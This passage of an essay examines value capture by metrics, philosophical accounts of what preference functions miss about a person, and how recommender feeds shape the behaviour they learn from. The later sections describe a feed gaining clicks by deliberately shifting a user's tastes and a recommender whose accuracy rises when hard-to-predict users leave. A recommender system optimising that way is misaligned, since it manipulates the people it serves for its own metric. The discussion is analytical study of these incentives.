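In all these arguments, somebody else uses numbers to describe Ruth. Nguyen is interested in what happens when people adopt a number as their own goal. He calls this value capture, and it has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or numerical one.
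3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen's opening example is a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday wearing Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera with their friend because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three they had a number for.

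Using a number isn't enough for value capture. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether they feel healthier and is prepared to stop, is using the number as a proxy and remains in charge of it. Learning a value from other people isn't capture either. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, and he gradually found his own reasons for loving it, as she would have hoped. But capture can be entirely voluntary, since many people buy a Fitbit because they want the number to motivate them.

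What Nguyen calls application capture can be hard to see from outside, because people still describe their values as they always did but apply them according to a metric. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her papers by its citation count. A survey of her values would not reveal this.

Nguyen offers several reasons why people favour clear numbers. One comes from psychology. People are more inclined to believe what they find easy to process, such as a claim in a legible font, and he suggests that numbers benefit from this because they are so familiar. Numbers are also easy to defend to others. Ruth can tell anyone that her photograph got 400 likes, but it is much harder to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is comforting on a bleak day (Nguyen's example). Finally, a clear goal is a pleasure in itself. Game players know exactly what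 they are trying to do and how well they are doing, which is seldom true in the rest of life, and adopting a metric gives people some of that relief outside the game.

The drawback is that people get their values "off the rack" instead of having them tailored. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people discover which goals suit them by trying them out. Interest and happiness are signs of a good fit, and boredom and misery are signs of a bad one. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and he was miserable. So he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home from climbing trips restored and happy. If he had let the scale determine his goals, he would have kept trying to move up it.

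A better metric wouldn't solve this. Nguyen's rule is to exercise every day until he gets a warm, cheerful feeling, which works for him because he can recognise the feeling. A large institution couldn't use that rule, because its staff need to apply the same standard to everyone and compare the results. Porter's point about hides and acres applies here too. The argument is that people live better with goals they can adjust in light of experience, that an institution's metrics have to stay fixed, and that someone captured by a metric won't adjust it.

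Nguyen's objection to value capture concerns well-being rather than freedom. He finds it tempting to say that value capture violates people's autonomy, but he is undecided, since everyone gets values from others to some extent. His objection therefore still applies when people choose their Fitbits and apps. He also thinks the harm is sometimes worth accepting, because people need a precise common goal to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate a country, though they don't need one for music.

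Nguyen's main evidence comes from law schools. By his account, Espeland and Sauder found in online discussions that most applicants had come to choose mainly by the US News ranking, whereas applicants once thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Some wanted a highly ranked school only because employers cared about rank, which is a response to an incentive and not value capture. Nguyen reports that a majority seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake, but it must be hard to tell the two motives apart from online posts, and an applicant could easily have both. The deans are a clearer case of incentives without capture, since many acted on a ranking they didn't believe in.

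Nguyen published *The Score*, a book on the subject, in 2026. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* quotes an interview about the book in which he describes his own value capture. He went into philosophy because he loved questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments, and he became obsessed with moving up. High-ranking journals mostly wanted technical work on narrow questions, so he wrote that, and it bored him. Eventually he realised that he had turned down better-paid careers for one that only made sense if he loved it, and was now writing philosophy he hated.

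This adds a description of capture from the inside to the paper's account, but it also complicates that account. Nguyen's boredom was the kind of feedback that Millgram describes, and he eventually acted on it, so the rankings delayed the tailoring of his values but didn't prevent it. His case doesn't show how often people escape, because anyone still captured would be unlikely to give that interview.

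### Numbers that users see and numbers that they don't

Likes and follower counts fit Nguyen's account well, and he uses them as examples. Suppose Ruth starts posting photographs from her tennis club to amuse her friends. After a year she is choosing the ones that will get the most likes, and she feels that a day with few likes was a bad day at the club. That would be value capture. If she earned money from the photographs, it might only be business. (Experiments have tested whether likes change what people post, and a later section covers them.)

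A ranking score, by contrast, doesn't meet Nguyen's second condition. In the earlier example, the taunt scored 0.36 for Ruth, but the number never appeared on her screen, so she couldn't have made it her goal. Ranking scores may still harm her by determining what she sees, and they also affect which of her photographs other people see and like. Those are separate objections that need their own evidence. A critic who objects to ranking because of value capture should be able to identify a number that people have adopted as a goal, and who has adopted it.

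Netflix's match percentage is a borderline case because it shows members a prediction about their taste. A member who uses it to cut fifty titles down to five is still choosing for herself, but one who always picks a 96 percent match over a 71 percent match she was curious about may be following the number instead of her own taste.

The people who work with hidden scores can see them, and Nguyen's account applies to groups as well as individuals. He mentions newspapers that chase clicks at the expense of their own sense of what is newsworthy. He also cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rankings, although they got no concrete reward for doing so.

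The music developers Seaver interviewed, who measured satisfaction by retention, may be an example of the same thing. If they built whatever brought listeners back and stopped asking whether anyone was satisfied, retention had replaced satisfaction as their goal. Listeners would have had to live with the result, even though the company's values, not theirs, had been captured. This diagnosis assumes that the company cared about satisfaction to begin with. It doesn't apply to a company that only ever wanted advertising revenue and pursued watch time to get it.

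## What a self has that a preference function lacks

A ranking score can't take over Ruth's values in Nguyen's sense, because she never sees it. Critics have another objection that would hold even if nobody adopted a number as a goal. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, complains that recommenders turn the user into an "input-output function" that takes in behavioural data and returns a recommendation. Strictly speaking, that function describes the software, and the preference function inside it represents Ruth. The objection is that Ruth has something no preference function could have.

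Philosophers have proposed several things that a preference function might lack. For each, an engineer can ask whether a better function could include it. If one could, the objection applies only to cruder functions.

Research on AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with people's values, has produced a systematic version of the complaint. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four assumptions that they call preferentist:

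1. People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a numerical function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. AI systems should meet this standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
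4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They cite recommender research as an example of the first assumption, because many papers presume that the item someone is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. Someone could reject the first assumption and keep the third by holding that people often fail to pursue their preferences but that software should still satisfy those preferences. So the assumptions need separate arguments, and the proposed missing features provide different arguments.

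### Wanting to want

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the structure of the will, rather than intelligence, distinguishes persons from other creatures. Pomona College's teaching notes on his paper define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but has no wish to take the drug, and who therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

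Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions make someone a person. He called a creature without them a wanton. A wanton may be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

Three addicts might take the same drug equally often. One hates the craving and fights it, and when he gives in, he feels moved by a force other than his own. Another has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him. The third is delighted to be addicted. Records of their doses would be identical, as would records of their viewing if the drug were celebrity gossip. The third addict is a reminder to critics of feeds that heavy use doesn't prove a divided will, since Ruth might watch tennis for four hours a day and be glad of it.

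A function could distinguish these addicts if it had more information, and Frankfurt's account does not rule out such a function. For example, software could give each item two numbers for Ruth, one for how much she wants it and one for how much she wants to be moved by that desire. Gossip might get 0.9 and −0.8, and jazz 0.4 and 0.

The result depends, however, on how the software combines the two numbers. If it adds them, gossip scores 0.1 and jazz wins. But on a tired evening Ruth's desire for gossip might rise to 1.3, and gossip would then win by 0.5 to 0.4. Adding treats her disapproval as one more want, which a strong enough craving can outweigh. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has taken a side on which desire should win, and he doesn't change sides when the craving gets stronger. A veto, like the one X applies to posts containing muted words, would represent this kind of disapproval better.

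Ruth may have no second number for much of what she scrolls past. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* extends Frankfurt's term "wanton" to single actions, so that a person acts wantonly when no second-order volition lies behind the desire that moves them. Ruth is a person in Frankfurt's sense, but she may well be scrolling wantonly at 11 p.m., and software that assigned her a view about every video would be making up most of those views.

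*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) makes the stronger claim that recommenders may not allow people to form second-order desires at all. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the people who set themselves time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had clearly formed some.

A harder question for Frankfurt is why the second-order desire should count as Ruth's own. The Pomona notes ask why anyone should stop at the second order. Ruth might disapprove of her taste for gossip and also suspect that her disapproval is snobbery she picked up from her mother. Frankfurt thought the series ends when someone identifies decisively with one of their desires. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it has no special authority over the desires it conflicts with. A preference function could include a third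 level, or a tenth, without giving us any reason to treat the top one as Ruth's real view.

A second-order desire can also be the one a person would be better off without. A man whose family taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men may wish he didn't feel it. A feed that followed that wish would help him avoid acknowledging the attraction.

### Judging a desire by its worth

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor modified Frankfurt's idea in a way that partly answers Watson. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains the change with ice cream. Someone on a beach who chooses vanilla over strawberry because they feel like it is making a weak evaluation, in Taylor's terms. If they then see a child drowning and drop the ice cream, they do so because they consider saving a life worthier than eating ice cream, not just because one desire is stronger, and they would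 rather be someone who wants to save the child. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. It sorts desires, motives and whole ways of life as noble or base, profound or superficial.

A person who stops liking vanilla has lost nothing and owes nobody an explanation. But if they stopped caring whether people drown, they couldn't dismiss it as a change of taste, and Meijer says the change would be both strange and frightening. For Taylor, this is because the standard for what they should care about doesn't depend on their desires, so one way to fall short of it is to stop wanting to meet it.

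This is hard to put into a preference function, even one with a separate number for worth. Suppose that in autumn Ruth thinks it is low to jeer at players who are having a breakdown on court, and tells her feed so. By spring she enjoys the jeering and no longer objects to it. A function that learns from her reports will drop its penalty on jeering. It will then describe her attitudes correctly, but it will leave out what in Taylor's view is the important fact, that she has become a worse person. To include that fact, the software would need a standard that doesn't change when Ruth's attitudes do. Someone at the company would have to choose the standard, or decide that Ruth's attitudes in autumn override her attitudes in spring. Neither option is obviously better than letting her enjoy the jeering.

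Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find a related gap without relying on Taylor's claim about independent standards. They call preference a thin concept because it only ranks one thing above another. Concepts such as beauty, humour and health are thick because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Ruth and her neighbour might both give 0.9 to a documentary about a hunger strike, Ruth because the strikers were brave and her neighbour because of the photography. If the next documentary is about brave people but badly filmed, their scores don't indicate which of them would want to see it.

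Their alternative is a three-stage model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options under several separate concepts, weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then decides. Software could imitate the first stage fairly well, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean, and Epstein and colleagues had one label posts on X for 19 values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites Taylor, likewise proposes "thick models of value". An engineer might add that ordinary recommenders already learn something similar, because Ruth and her neighbour have watched other films, and their vectors will differ if their reasons do. This is fair if the log is long and reflects their reasons.

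Much of what a feed does requires no judgement about which desires are worthier. Whether Ruth sees tennis or jazz first is a matter of taste, like choosing between vanilla and strawberry. Talk of higher and lower desires also risks just ranking educated people's tastes above everyone else's. Taylor answers that even utilitarians, who try to do without such distinctions, think people ought to care about the happiness of others. This shows that it's hard to live without any distinctions of worth, but it doesn't justify ranking particular tastes, such as opera above gossip.

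### Values that don't share a scale

Ruth might also care about things in ways that no single scale can represent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. Treating these as amounts of one thing would lose the differences between them, because respect for a stranger isn't a smaller amount of the love people have for their children.

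A preference function can rank options without representing the reasons for the ranking, but it runs into difficulty when different values leave someone unable to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, where a person prefers neither option and doesn't like them equally either. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

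Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Suppose a person deciding whether to emigrate prefers neither staying nor leaving. They would certainly prefer staying with a slightly higher wage to staying at their current one. But the extra money doesn't settle whether to emigrate, so they still don't prefer staying to leaving. If the two options had been tied, like two identical tins of soup, any improvement to one would have broken the tie.

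No function that gives each option a single number can fit these preferences. To fit them, a function *u* would have to make *u*(X) greater than *u*(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y.

1. The person prefers neither A nor B, so neither number is greater, and *u*(A) = *u*(B).
2. The person prefers A+ to A, so *u*(A+) > *u*(A).
3. It follows that *u*(A+) > *u*(B), so the person must prefer A+ to B.
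4. But they don't, so there is no such function.

The proof doesn't depend on how much data anyone has collected, so a longer log wouldn't help. A company could settle for a function that gets every actual preference right but also ranks pairs that the person doesn't rank. One such function in this case assigns A = 1, A+ = 2 and B = 3, but it puts B above A+, a preference the person doesn't have.

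One objection is that the person has a preference but hasn't discovered it, since nobody can foresee life in a strange country. This probably explains some apparent gaps, but it is less convincing for someone who has lived in both places and still can't say which they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete.

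Another objection is that gaps are irrational because they let people trade themselves into a loss. Someone who has A+ might exchange it for B, having no preference between them, and then exchange B for A for the same reason, ending up with something they like less than A+. Economists call this a money pump. If the objection worked, it would support the second preferentist assumption, and a company might argue that its software is more rational than its users because it ranks everything. But the person can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, a rule Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Having given up A+, they would refuse A and keep B.

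A richer function can represent a gap by giving each option two numbers, one for freedom and one for security, and counting an option as preferred to another only if it is at least as high on both and higher on at least one. If A is (8, 2), A+ is (8, 3) and B is (1, 9), then A+ is preferred to A, but neither of them is preferred to B, and B is not preferred to either.

But a feed has to put something first. Suppose Ruth has no preference between long reports from a war, which she feels she ought to follow, and posts from her sister. If the reports score 0.41 and her sister's posts 0.40, the reports come first every day for a month, even though Ruth doesn't prefer them. Rules that add variety would soften this, though they respond to similarity between posts rather than to gaps in her preferences. Software that kept separate scores for different values could alternate between the two or let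 Ruth choose. X's separate predictions don't help here, because they concern users' actions rather than their values, and X adds them into one score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept using a single number to represent preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Choosing between two clips of the same match is such a task, but dividing an evening between the news, time with a sister and sleep may not be. Gaps in people's preferences are also a problem for the fourth assumption, because a company can't add up everyone's preferences unless each person's can be expressed as a number.

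### Choosing whom to become

So far the question has been whether a function could describe Ruth as she is. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them. In one example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say it's wonderful but that you can't understand what it's like until you've done it. Paul's real-life example is having a first child. The standard way to choose is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and pick the best. But you can't know what the new life is like before you live it, and living it may change what you care about, so your present preferences may not be those of the person who lives with the result.

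The same problem affects anyone who chooses on Ruth's behalf. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three kinds of video, now and after each of two possible years.

| | Ruth now | After a year of opera | After a year of gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Opera | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Gossip | 2 | 2 | 9 |

If the feed goes by what Ruth wants now, it should stick to tennis. Either change is an improvement by the standard of what she would want afterwards, and the two are equally good, since in both cases she would be watching something she rates at 9 instead of 8. But many people would say that Ruth had grown in one case and been worn down in the other, and the ratings don't measure that difference.

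The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving weight to the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. Suitable weights would give the feed an answer, but opera and gossip would still tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar point from the third assumption. If Ruth's preferences changed only because she learned some facts, the software could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. When her values themselves change, neither her old preferences nor her new ones are better informed, and the instruction to satisfy her preferences becomes ambiguous. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods of training language models on people's preferences for mostly ignoring the problem and treating preferences as static.

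Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) helps to explain why opera and gossip seem different. Callard describes people who work at coming to value something they don't yet fully appreciate, such as a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. The student can't give a complete reason for going, because she would have to understand the music to do so, but she partly grasps its value and knows that her grasp is poor. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a fuller reason to come. Ruth takes part in changing herself if she struggles through opera for a reason like this, but not if she slides into gossip because it keeps appearing.

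The difference lies in how the change came about, so a function could capture it by scoring whole histories instead of single videos. It could give a high score to years in which Ruth worked at something and a low score to years in which she drifted. But saying that some function fits can mean very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits perfectly but explains nothing. A useful function must be simple enough to learn from evidence and apply to new cases, and nobody has a simple rule that separates growth from drift.

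A company also cannot avoid the question by leaving people's preferences alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that systems which structure interaction "are never neutral". Few people object when public health campaigns deliberately try to change people's desire to smoke, an example the paper gives.

Paul's argument fits a feed less well than Callard's, because no single video changes a person as much as becoming a vampire would. Aspiration proceeds by small steps, such as Ruth watching ten minutes of *Tosca* and stopping, and an engagement log can be misleading about each one. If she stops after ten minutes on three Sundays in a row, she may be making an effort to appreciate opera, though the obvious inference is that she dislikes it. She could tell the software her aim, as people do when they sign up for a language course, but she would also need to be able to change it. A beginner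 may want the famous tunes and find a year later that she had wanted whole acts all along.

### Prediction from people like you

Recommenders predict what Ruth wants from what similar people did. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this practice, which no improvement in the function would change. In *Listening to Algorithms*, which Brown discusses at length, Doyle compares it to the actuarial reasoning an insurer uses to set a young man's premium from the accidents of other young men. Doyle's main example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. There would be something wrong with announcing that you are angry on the basis of its estimate.

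The argument is roughly that Ruth settles what she believes, wants and intends by making up her mind, whereas inferring these things from a generalisation about a group treats them as facts about her, like her height. Using such a generalisation to draw conclusions about one's own mind or someone else's therefore fails to respect the person's role in deciding. Doyle draws on a similar worry in criminal law, where people object to a court holding someone's group membership against them, even if the statistics are correct.

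This applies only to some questions about Ruth. She can answer whether she wants to watch another match by deciding, but if she asks whether she'll regret it in the morning, she would do well to consult the log, which may be a better guide than her own optimism. Doyle, in *There's Something About Authority*, gives a rule for the first kind of question. When someone says what is on their mind at present, others should presume that it's true, and anyone who disagrees must be able to explain what misled the person.

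Netflix doesn't break the rule by trusting its members' viewing over their star ratings, because a star rating isn't a statement about what someone wants to watch tonight. But suppose Ruth tells a feed this evening that she wants no gossip, and the company shows her some because people like her usually click on it. The company has overridden her word with a statistic, without explaining how she could be mistaken. A function can't include Ruth's standing to decide, because that standing concerns who has the final say over the function. If the company added a term for her stated wishes, it would still set the term's weight. But the rules for using the function can give her the final say, as a mute button does.

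### Hao and Farah

Brown thinks that prediction from similar people can also help someone become more authentic. He thinks authenticity has at least two dimensions. One is volitional alignment, Frankfurt's term for agreement between what moves a person and what they endorse. Brown's example of someone who lacks it is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents but truly wants to paint. The other dimension is self-understanding. The lawyer has to realise why she is unhappy before she can do anything about it, and she may not until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the job. Brown argues that if other people can prompt such discoveries, a feed can too.

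He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and now gives little thought to being bisexual. Hao notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he must behave online like one of them, and begins to want to explore that part of himself. The example is based on the BBC journalist Ellie House's experience with Netflix and Spotify.

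The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* remarks that Netflix's system seemed to understand House's sexuality better than she did, but that not everyone who enjoys such films or music is gay or bisexual. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of a service's female listeners are gay or bisexual, and that it suggests a "sapphic" playlist to 60 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. Of every 1,000 women, 30 gay or bisexual listeners and 95 others would get the playlist, so about three quarters of the recipients would be straight. A woman who took the suggestion as proof that she was gay or bisexual would usually be wrong, but it would give some women good reason to ask whether they are.

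Brown replies to Doyle that Hao and House used what they saw to ask questions the software couldn't answer, and then answered them for themselves, rather than believing something about themselves because software had implied it. Doyle accepts the distinction and limits the argument to "cases of pure deference", where someone takes a prediction at face value instead of weighing it with their other evidence. Brown adds that it can be sensible to learn from people like oneself even about large decisions. Someone wondering whether to have a child might ask how parents with similar lives and personalities have found it. Pettigrew defends this, but Paul disputes it because what suited most people may not suit the person asking.

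Brown's defence works only if people have some idea why they see what they see, and his next example shows what can happen when they guess wrong. Farah is a Muslim woman from a conservative family who now considers herself progressive. Her feed shows a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she still behaves like one, is annoyed with herself, and cuts down on contact with her relatives. But the feed may have chosen those posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she never had.

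Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, San Francisco's best-known gay neighbourhood, though he has less to lose because he already knew he was bisexual. Even the company may not know why its system made a recommendation. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to be recommending films to them by race. Netflix replied that it didn't ask members their race, which was no doubt true, but a model can find a pattern that closely tracks race without being designed to. Brown compares the situation with advice from a partner. If you ask whether to take a new job, a simple yes is worth something, but if your partner says you'd make a good manager, you learn how they see you and can disagree.

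### Serving a person without a model of one

An engineer could accept every argument so far and still object that a model can serve a self without containing one. A railway timetable, for example, serves both a woman going to a funeral and a man going to a football match, though it contains nothing about grief or football.

That is correct, and it defeats the simplest form of the complaint, that the reduction is a fault in itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't ask for a model of a self either. They would replace the third assumption with the standards of a role, so that a general AI assistant would aim to be a good assistant. It would admit to being unsure what the person wants, leave hard choices to them, let their values grow without manipulating them, and refuse to help them hurt others. Human professionals already work to standards like these. When Ruth asks for a tax guide, a librarian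 who knows almost nothing about her still won't hand her a thriller just because people like her prefer thrillers.

Unlike a feed, however, the timetable lists every train and lets the passenger choose. If the railway showed each passenger only the trains that similar people had taken, the woman might never learn about the one that would get her to the funeral on time. The more a system chooses for someone, the more its omissions matter. A model with no place for second-order desires does little harm when Ruth searches for a grouting video, but it may do a good deal when it chooses what she watches in the evenings, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

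Critics often fail to distinguish the charge that a feed is wrong about Ruth from the charge that the company behind it treats her with disrespect. Ruth's husband expects her to order the fish, and he is nearly always right. His expecting it doesn't insult her, but ordering it for her before she could speak would, even on the nights when she wanted fish. The friend who stops buying her jazz records once she objects was wrong about her but not disrespectful.

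Inaccuracy and disrespect therefore need different remedies. More data and a richer function can make a model of Ruth more accurate, and could partly capture her second-order desires and the gaps between her values. They don't address disrespect, which depends on whether she can overrule the model. Letting her overrule it may even make its predictions of her clicks worse, if she keeps asking for things she then doesn't open.

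Respecting what Ruth says she wants is difficult because she can disagree with herself. At noon she asks for no gossip, and at 11 p.m. she asks for it back. Under Doyle's presumption, her word counts both times, since each time she is saying what she wants at that moment. Frankfurt would favour the noon request if it expresses the desire she identifies with, but at 11 p.m. she may say that it was snobbery. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment dealt with this by taking effect the next day, so that people set them before the temptation arrived. This gives Ruth's earlier choice authority over her later one, but only because she chose the arrangement herself and can change it tomorrow.

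## How recommendations alter the behaviour they learn from

A feed learns from a user's behaviour, but it also affects that behaviour and then learns from the result. For example, what a user wants to watch at 11 p.m. may depend partly on what she has been watching since noon.

This feedback loop has four steps. The feed shows Ruth a few of the available items. She responds to what she sees. The log records her responses, but not how she would have responded to items she wasn't shown. Engineers then train the model on the log, and the new model selects what she sees next.

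A user's response to an item depends partly on where the feed puts it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Americans screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked them to pick up to three posts to read. Each screenshot had a fixed set of ten posts, and the researchers rotated their order between participants. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that people would pick it by about 40 percent. (If the chance was 30 percent at the top, it would be about 20 percent lower down.) Few participants said that position had influenced them, and it made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. A model trained on these clicks without correcting for position would overrate whatever was already at the top.

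People often confuse three effects of the feedback loop between recommendations and behaviour. The range of items Ruth sees can narrow while her tastes stay the same. Her tastes can also change, which is called a preference shift. Finally, the feed can get more engagement because it changed her tastes, in which case training may come to favour recommendations that change people's tastes.

### Tennis at 52 percent, jazz at 48

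Suppose Ruth clicks on 52 percent of the tennis videos she sees and 48 percent of the jazz videos. The feed shows her 100 videos on each topic, estimates both rates correctly, and from then on shows only tennis, the topic with the higher estimate. After another 1,000 videos, tennis makes up 92 percent of all her clicks, and anyone reading her history would think she strongly prefers tennis, though she likes jazz almost as much. The feed gains little from showing only tennis, which gets 520 clicks from those 1,000 videos, when an even mix would have got 500.

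The feed may also settle on the wrong topic. With only 100 tries of each, there is about a one in four chance that jazz gets more clicks than tennis. If tennis had an unlucky run and got 45 clicks, the feed would switch to jazz, whose estimate would settle near 48 percent and probably stay ahead for good. The feed corrects its estimate of a topic only by showing it, so overestimates get corrected, but a topic it stops showing because of a low estimate stays underrated.

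Suppose that after the trial, each tennis video makes the next one slightly more appealing to Ruth, raising her chance of clicking on it by 0.02 percentage points. Her interest in jazz stays the same.

| After 1,000 more videos | Tastes stay fixed | Tennis grows on her |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis videos shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks on them | 520 | 620 |
| Tennis as a share of all her clicks | 92% | 93% |
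| Chance she clicks on tennis | 52% | 72% |
| Chance she clicks on jazz | 48% | 48% |

In both cases, the feed keeps showing her the same topic, and her history looks almost the same. The rising click rate is a better clue, but it could also be because Wimbledon had started or the feed had got better at choosing among tennis videos. A more reliable test is to go back to showing her equal numbers of both topics. If only her exposure had narrowed, she would click on them about equally again.

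When tennis grows on her, the feed gets 100 extra clicks, but it would have shown her tennis anyway. To see how a feed could gain by setting out to change her, suppose instead that tennis stays at 52 percent and each jazz video raises her chance of clicking on jazz by 0.04 points. A feed that goes by its current estimates shows tennis and gets 520 clicks from 1,000 videos. A feed that plans for all 1,000 shows jazz, and as her chance of clicking climbs from 48 to 88 percent, it gets about 680. Jazz pulls ahead only after about 200 videos, so a feed that planned less far ahead would leave her taste for jazz alone. (She might be delighted to have acquired it. The example shows when changing someone pays, not when it harms them.)

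Real feeds have rules that weaken this narrowing, though they may not remove it. X, for example, spreads out posts that are too similar and tries out some that few people have seen.

### Growing alike with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, by Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt, isolated recommendations' effects on behaviour by keeping users' tastes fixed. The researchers simulated communities of 100 users. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item they hadn't picked before, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the recommender had ranked it. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the top one to be picked ahead of it.

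The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that at least one had picked. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained a recommender only once, users became slightly too alike and then recovered. When they retrained it at every step on the latest behaviour, users kept growing more alike than their tastes justified. This happened with every method they tried, including the vector multiplication that many real systems use, except random order.

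The evidence that users are worse off is weaker than the title suggests. The claim in the abstract is only that behaviour became more uniform "without increasing utility". Users who got less utility did tend to become more like their nearest neighbour in the system, but this may not have caused the loss, because a model that represented unusual tastes badly would produce both results.

Users can also become more alike while each sees a wider range of things. If Ruth buys only tennis books, her neighbour buys only cookbooks, and a shop persuades them both to add the same three bestsellers, each reads more widely but their shelves become more alike. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by simulating repeated retraining with Amazon data. Individual purchases became more varied while demand concentrated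 on a few popular products, and some recommenders made buyers more similar over time. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added music streaming. Individual variety could again grow as people followed more recommendations, but the effect on overall demand depended on the recommender and the market, though popular items often gained. Experiments are needed to show how real people's consumption changes.

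### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes move. They use "filter bubble" only for the limited selection a feed shows, and "echo chamber" for an interest that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens. In the simplest version of their model, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it, μ, by a fixed rule:

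new μ = (1 + *k*) × old μ + *b*

If *k* is 0.1 and *b* is 0, an interest of 1 grows by a tenth with each showing and reaches about 117 after 50. If *k* is −0.1 and *b* is 0.1, an interest of 3 falls back towards 1 and stays there, much as people tire of a song. The result depends on whether exposure strengthens or weakens an interest, and the paper doesn't measure which is more common.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a result for interests that move partly at random. Under mild conditions, an interest goes to one extreme or the other if each showing moves it by a limited amount and if strong interests and strong dislikes both tend to get stronger. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. But critics of feeds tend to miss that such a person would end up at an extreme even with a random feed, provided it kept showing the same items, and that the recommender affects only how fast this happens.

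To compare speeds, the researchers simulated a user choosing among 100 items, five at a time, with each click or failure to click nudging the user's interest in that item. Random recommendations moved interests most slowly. Two standard learning methods moved them faster, and a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly was faster still. Better prediction therefore made the problem worse. The fastest of all chose whichever items had the most changeable appeal. (The paper says every interest in this simulation goes to an extreme, but for about half the items a click lowers interest, and those interests should mostly hover around the middle.)

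The best remedies they found were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones, ideally at a steady rate, so that no item has to be recommended indefinitely. YouTube has plenty of new videos, but even an endless supply of new tennis videos wouldn't help if Ruth's growing interest is in tennis as a whole.

### When changing the audience improves the score

A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher if its predictions improve or if its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that users can become easier to predict as a group without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a service has 100 users and predicts half of them correctly 90 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent of the time, for an average of 75 percent. If 25 of the less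 predictable users leave because they dislike the service, its average accuracy rises to 80 percent.

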